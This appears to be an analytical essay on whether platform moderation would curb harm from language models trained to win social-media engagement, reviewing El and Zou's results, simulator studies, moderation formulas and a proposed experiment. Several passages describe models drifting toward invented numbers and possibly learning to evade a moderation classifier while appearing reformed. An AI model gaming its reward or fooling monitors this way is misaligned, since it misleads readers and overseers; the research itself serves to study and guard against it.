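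At the start, 20% of users posted the same message, which suggested that nobody needs a gun registry when President Obama has everyone's personal information. Without intervention, 40% of users ended up misinformed, compared with 24% with exposure control. If both figures include the users who started the rumour, the algorithm prevented most of the further spread.

The algorithm had access to information that platforms lack, namely which simulated users were misinformed. The test also used only one message, which a fact-checker might well have called an opinion or a joke. It shows that reducing the reach of known spreaders slows a known rumour, as one would expect. Huang and colleagues' simulated users are better grounded than El and Zou's because they were trained on real Twitter data, and they matched real users' actions about 66% of the time.

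The Bluesky simulation is more relevant to posts that stay within the rules, because the three hateful posts it focused on used coded language about transgender people, Muslims and diversity programmes, with no slurs or calls for violence. Acting against the accounts that most amplified posts reduced the spread of the hateful posts by 7.5% to 12.9% in well-connected networks, and that of a harmless post by 5.7%. Warning labels made the hateful posts spread further.

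These effects are modest. Even if every user had passed the hateful posts on to their followers, the posts would have reached only 8% to 24% of the people who actually reposted them. Huang infers that most of the others saw the posts through Bluesky's algorithmic feeds. The simulator leaves out those feeds, which were probably the main way the posts spread, so it can't measure the effect of demoting the posts in them.

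In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse of demotion on 13,835 simulated users. Adding two posts from reliable news outlets to a feed of 40 raised the share of users' actions that involved news from 1.1% to 7.6%. Moving the same two posts to the top of the feed raised it to 40.8%. If position matters that much, pushing a post down the feed should greatly reduce engagement with it. But Li and colleagues checked only the effect of adding news, not of moving it, against a study of real people, and real users seem unlikely to devote two-fifths of their activity to two news posts.

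Simulated engagement can depend heavily on the action limit and the instructions given to simulated users. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, compared a chronological feed with algorithmic ones. When each simulated user could take at most 12 actions per round, the type of feed made no difference. When they raised the limit to 20, one of the algorithmic feeds produced more activity (16.9 actions compared with 15.6). That is a lot for a feed of ten posts, so they instructed the users to behave more realistically. Activity fell to about two actions, and the difference between the feeds shrank or disappeared.

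Sarangi and colleagues conclude that researchers must check such findings against real data before making strong claims about people. The same caution applies to any moderation layer added to El and Zou's testbed, which trains its writers to win likes but has no moderation. So far, the simulators with moderation don't include that training.

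## How much of the measured harm moderation would reach

El and Zou's counts include posts that a real platform would have removed or shown to fewer people. Sorting the flagged posts by what a platform would do with them gives a rough correction, but the result depends heavily on how much harm a made-up number in a post does, which nobody has measured.

### Removed, demoted and untouched harm

For each kind of harm, let *r* be the share that the platform removes before anyone sees it, *d* the share of the rest that it demotes, and *c* the cut in a demoted post's views. Then:

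**untouched share = (1 − r)(1 − d)**

**remaining harm = (1 − r)(1 − dc)**

Suppose 100 harmful posts would each get 1,000 views without moderation. The platform removes 40 of them, demotes half of the other 60, and cuts the views of the demoted posts by 60%. The 30 untouched posts still get 30,000 views and the 30 demoted posts get 12,000, so 42% of the harm remains.

This works only if harm is proportional to views and the posts the platform catches are typical of their kind in harm and popularity. If moderators usually remove a post after it has had half the views it would otherwise get, *r* should be half as large.

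When there are several kinds of harm, each counts in proportion to its size:

**total remaining share = Σ H(k)(1 − r(k))(1 − d(k)c(k)) / Σ H(k)**

Here H(k) is the harm that kind *k* would do without moderation. El and Zou's counts of flagged posts can stand in for H(k), but using them assumes that every flagged post is equally harmful and equally widely seen. El and Zou report how often each model's posts won, but not whether flagged posts won more often than the rest.

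### The calculation for El and Zou's models

As a starting point, suppose a platform removes every post flagged for unsafe encouragement and does nothing about invented numbers. This overstates how much unsafe encouragement moderation would remove, since the unsafe probe also covers some content that platforms allow. It slightly understates the effect on invented numbers, since fact-checkers would catch a few of them.

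For Qwen with text feedback, training raised the rate of unsafe posts by 0.26 percentage points and the rate of invented numbers by 3.13, a total of 3.39. Removing every unsafe post would eliminate about 8% of this rise, but 28% of the posts flagged after training, because Qwen already produced many unsafe posts before training.

Before training, the same rule would have removed 49% of the flagged posts. Training shifted Qwen's output towards posts that the rule doesn't cover. The combined rate would therefore rise proportionally more with moderation, nearly tripling from 1.66% to 4.79%, than without it, where it roughly doubles from 3.26% to 6.65%.

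The table repeats the calculation for both models and both simulated audiences, using text feedback throughout.

| Model and audience | Change in unsafe posts (points) | Change in invented numbers (points) | Share of the rise removed | Share of all flagged posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, film characters | +0.26 | +3.13 | 8% | 28% |
| Llama, film characters | +0.39 | −2.25 | All of it | 20% |
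| Qwen, demographic profiles | −0.07 | +2.09 | None | 26% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | +0.03 | −0.20 | All of it | 19% |

Llama's only rise is in unsafe encouragement, so removal would reach all of it. The share of the rise that moderation would reach ranges from none to all, depending on the model and the audience.

Much of this spread is noise. Qwen's 0.26 points amount to about three posts, and in one of the probe's three runs, the unsafe rate fell from 1.95% before training to 1.86% after. The share of all flagged posts is steadier, at 19% to 28%, because it doesn't depend on a small difference between two small numbers.

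Some posts may also be counted twice, since one post could glamorise a stunt and include an invented figure for how many people have tried it. El and Zou don't report how often the two probes flagged the same post. If all 19 of Qwen's unsafe posts also contained invented numbers, there would be 49 flagged posts instead of 68, and removing the 19 unsafe posts would cut that total by 39%. The 8% is best treated as an illustration of the method.

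### What happens with other assumptions

The next table compares different platform behaviours for Qwen with text feedback and the film characters. The last row uses the 95% cut in views that Nextdoor's filter achieved for offensive posts.

| Unsafe posts | Invented numbers | Share of the rise that remains | Share of all flagged harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all | Leaves alone | 92% | 72% |
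| Removes half, and halves the views of half the rest | Leaves alone | 95% | 83% |
| Removes all | Demotes a fifth, cutting their views by 80% | 78% | 61% |
| Removes all | Cuts the views of all by 95% | 5% | 4% |

The rise hardly depends on how well the platform enforces its safety rules. Removing another 10% of the unsafe posts would lower the rise by less than one percentage point, while cutting another 10% of the views of invented numbers would lower it by about nine.

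Enforcement matters more for the total, and it may be much weaker than the first row implies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Gummadi, Weber and Dash, 2026) compared moderation systems on 4,000 hand-labelled Bluesky posts. On a random sample, Bluesky's own system had an F1 score of 0.22. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that break a rule) with recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags), and a perfect system scores 1. If Bluesky's system flagged no innocent posts, it would have caught only 12% of the violations. It may have caught more, but only if it also flagged some innocent posts.

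The best general-purpose AI models in the same comparison scored 0.60, so they would catch at least 43% of violations. Platforms could therefore raise *r* a good deal with existing tools.

The result in the last row of the table is much harder to achieve. A platform would have to compare every number in every post with a source, roughly as El and Zou's probe does. It would then demote correct numbers that happen to be missing from the source, so a post that mentions "more than 80 years of history" at Roland Garros would lose 95% of its readers.

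### Whether the untouched posts do harm

Qwen's result can be read to mean that moderation would miss most of the harm, and that El and Zou's warning therefore still holds. Nearly everything training added was invented numbers, which few platform rules forbid. The vaccine study also found that mild posts can do more total damage than flagrant ones if enough people see them.

A sceptic can reply that the probe counts many harmless posts. A platform that ignores a post giving a death toll of 80 instead of "at least 78" allows little harm. On this view, moderation already deals with the posts that matter, and most of the posts it leaves alone are just sloppily written.

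The disagreement comes down to one number. Let *h* be the harm of an average post with an invented number, divided by the harm of an average unsafe post. Removing the unsafe posts then eliminates this share of the added harm:

**share removed = 0.26 / (0.26 + 3.13h)**

If an invented number does as much harm as an unsafe post, removing unsafe posts would prevent 8% of the added harm. If it does a hundredth as much, removing them would prevent 89%. Removal would prevent most of the added harm only if an invented number does less than about one-twelfth as much harm as an unsafe post.

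The Quetta post surely does less than one-twelfth as much harm as a post that persuades somebody to ride on a train roof. But *h* is an average, and a few bad posts could account for most of it. Training added about 32 posts with invented numbers. If one of them gave a wrong dose for a medicine and did as much harm as three unsafe posts, *h* would exceed one-twelfth even if the other 31 were harmless.

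Both probes also miss some harm. The allergy-drug headline, for example, misleads using only numbers from the article. Suppose training made another 1% of posts misleading in this way, and that these were as harmful as the unsafe posts. Removal would then reach only 21% of the added harm, even if *h* were zero. The sceptic is right that an untouched post may be harmless, but a flagged post may be harmless too, and a post that neither probe flagged may be the most harmful of all.

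For Qwen, the counts support only the claim that ordinary removal rules would leave most of the added inaccuracies online. Showing that most of the added harm would also remain requires a value for *h*.

### Training a writer under moderation

The analysis so far keeps the posts the same and changes only how the platform treats them. A model trained on a moderated platform would probably write different posts, because moderation would change which ones win.

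El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the winning post. Suppose a post with an invented death toll gets 13 votes and an accurate one gets 7. If the platform demotes the inaccurate post and its votes fall in proportion to its views, the accurate post wins if those views fall by more than 46%. With a 40% cut, the inaccurate post still wins by 7.8 to 7, and the model learns the same thing it would have learned without the demotion. If the original vote were 11 to 9, any cut above 18% would be enough.

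A sufficiently large and accurate penalty would therefore teach the model restraint. But suppose the classifier is inaccurate, catching "80 dead" and missing "far more dead than officials admit". Posts like the second would keep winning and go into the training data, so the model may learn to exaggerate without using digits, which a probe for numbers would record as an improvement.

El and Zou suggest using probes during training to detect and suppress bad behaviour, but they warn that individual probes can't cover every way a model might misbehave. They also found that OpenAI can block training before any post exists. Its service rejected their job to train GPT-4o mini on election content, but had no comparable block on training for social media engagement.

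When Facebook hid users' comments, those users kept commenting as before. A model may adapt more readily to unannounced demotion, because during training a post with fewer viewers earns a smaller reward.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, work out where such a writer would end up. In their model, a user starts with the post they sincerely want to write, *x*, and gains by moving it towards a popular trend, but pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance. With a single scale of sensationalism and a gain of 1 for each step up it, the user picks the *z* that maximises:

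**z − k(z − x)²**

Here *k* sets the penalty for straying from the sincere version, and a post above the filter's limit gains nothing. Without a filter, a user whose sincere post is at x does best by publishing at x + 1/(2k). A user with a sincere post at 2 and a *k* of 0.1 would therefore publish at 7, but a filter with a limit of 5 would bring that down to 5. A user with the same sincere post and a *k* of 0.25 would publish at 4 with or without the filter.

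Posts do bunch at the line, as Zuckerberg feared. But Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that a permitted post never ends up further from its sincere version with a filter than without one. The user at 5 is less sensational than the same user would be at 7 with no filter, so in this model bunching is a sign that moderation is working.

The proof is less reassuring when a post can be sensational in more than one way. If the filter measures only invented numbers, the same formula predicts no change in how much users use misleading framing. Writers with a fixed amount of effort might even put more of it into framing, but the formula doesn't include such a limit. Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, so how real writers divide their effort is still unknown.

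Moderation may also change what non-toxic writers post, which a count of harmful posts alone would not show. *Spiral of Silence* (2025), another theoretical paper, finds that in a politically neutral setting, moderating toxic posts leads to more non-toxic ones. When the model includes political hostility, the effect on non-toxic writers depends on their ideological group.

### A headline writer with a clickbait penalty

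Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, built something close to an engagement optimiser with demotion inside it. A language model rewrites a plain news headline one word at a time while two smaller models score each possible next word. One rewards engaging devices such as curiosity or emotion, and the other penalises clickbait:

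**score = log p + λ(pos) × engagement − λ(neg) × clickbait**

Here *p* is the probability that the language model gives the word, and the two λs set the strength of the reward and the penalty.

The researchers conclude that pursuing engagement doesn't inevitably produce clickbait, which appears when nothing restrains it. That may be true, but their evidence is five headlines, each rewritten with and without the penalty. They collected no click data or human ratings.

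The examples are also unconvincing. A plain headline about a gambling boom in Venezuela became "Venezuela's Desperate Situation Ignites a Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets" without the penalty and "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck" with it. The second is not much calmer. A report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the figure and adds an insinuation.

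This looks a little like movement to just inside the line, though five examples can't establish that either. The penalty model learned what clickbait is from headlines that GPT-4o mini was instructed to write. It separated these from real Reuters headlines almost perfectly, but that is an easy test. Some training labels are also doubtful. For example, one headline written under an instruction to use "Lists or Superlatives" contains neither. A rewrite can also mislead readers without using the style of GPT-4o mini's clickbait.

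Most importantly, Aperstein and colleagues applied the penalty while the model was generating headlines, not during training, so the model couldn't learn which headlines escaped the penalty and adapt. They name reinforcement-based generation, human judgements and real engagement data as future work, and an experiment with all three would be much more informative.

### How publishers responded to Facebook's penalties

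The most direct evidence of adaptation comes from people. In August 2016, Facebook began demoting Pages that repeatedly posted clickbait headlines. Pages had an incentive to stop, since their posts would then no longer lose reach (Poynter, 2016).

German publishers seem to have responded to Facebook's August 2016 change, though not dramatically. Clickbait use on Facebook by 37 news outlets had been growing but began to decline after the change. It remained above its level from before Facebook's first penalty in 2014, which had made no visible difference to the trend. Readers also reacted less to outlets that used a lot of clickbait, so some outlets might have cut back even without a penalty.

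In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) studied Facebook's demotion of engagement bait in December 2017. They compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which hadn't changed its ranking. Visits from Facebook fell by 14% relative to those from Twitter. The loss fell on the most recently founded quarter of the sites, where the estimates imply a drop of about 37%.

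Sites that were good at attracting traffic from search engines recovered by January, while the others didn't. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the skilled sites found equally effective replacements for engagement bait, or perhaps ways to game the new system. The replacements could have been better journalism or subtler bait, but the study can't distinguish between them because it measured traffic, not the posts.

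The 14% figure is also uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and a check for an earlier trend showed a larger relative fall, of about 20%, between October and November, before Facebook had changed anything. That earlier fall wasn't statistically significant, but visits from Facebook may already have been declining.

Ranking changes can also increase the supply of content a platform wants. Facebook updated its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour informative news. Garz and Szucs, in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (2023), compared what German newspapers posted there with what they printed, and found that the changes increased substantive political news on Facebook by about 30%. The print editions are a good comparison because Facebook's ranking had no direct effect on them. The result gives some support to the idea that an optimiser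 could learn restraint, but newspapers, unlike a model trained only on likes, already had these stories and had reputations to protect.

### A test with moderation inside the reward

An experiment could replace much of this guesswork. It would mainly compare three versions of the same writing model: one untrained, one trained to win likes without moderation, and one trained with removal and demotion affecting its reward. All three would then write posts about the same new articles, and the researchers would run each set of posts through the same moderation system.

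Applying moderation to the model trained without it gives the fixed-post estimate that the formulas above approximate. The difference between that estimate and the result for the model trained under moderation is the effect of adapting to moderation.

Existing simulators have most of what researchers need to measure how much of the harm moderation would reach. Fidone and colleagues' paired runs can isolate the effect of moderation. Huang and colleagues' simulator controls exposure, and its simulated users can reply, dislike a post, unfollow its author or do nothing. Neither simulator trains its users to win an audience, so researchers would have to add El and Zou's training.

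The experiment would need several features that El and Zou's lacks:

- **A policy label on every post.** Reviewers apply one platform's written rules and mark each post for removal, demotion or no action, without knowing whether a harm probe flagged it. A model can do most of the labelling if people check a random sample.
- **Reach inside the reward.** A removed post earns nothing, and a demoted post goes to fewer simulated users, who are free to ignore it. The model's reward is the total number of likes.
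- **Separate classifiers for training and measurement.** If the same classifier does both jobs, a model that learns to fool it will appear to have reformed.
- **A separate measure of harm.** Real people read a sample of the posts, including some that no probe flagged, and researchers record what they believe and intend to do before and after. This would supply an estimate of *h*.
- **Three totals.** The researchers report removed, demoted and untouched harm separately, along with the number of harmless posts that lost reach.

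The labels will probably be less reliable for borderline posts than for posts that clearly break a rule. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), the language model Gemma 4, given the full policy, had an F1 score of 92 out of 100 on moderated posts, 81 on "near-moderated" posts, and 52 on random posts. A writer that has learned to stay just inside the rules would produce mostly near-moderated posts, so human reviewers should concentrate on those.

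Researchers would also need about 39,000 posts from each model, compared with El and Zou's 1,024, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe posts from 1.60% to 1.86%. Computing power would not be an obstacle, since El and Zou's entire set of experiments took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because a single run could produce an unusual strategy.

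If the model trained under moderation produced less of the harm that moderation would remove, but more of the harm it would leave up, than the model trained without it, it would have learned to work around the rules. If it produced less of both, it would have learned to write less harmful posts overall. If readers still had accurate beliefs and unchanged plans after reading the posts that moderation would leave up, the sceptic would be right about the probes, whatever the model had learned.
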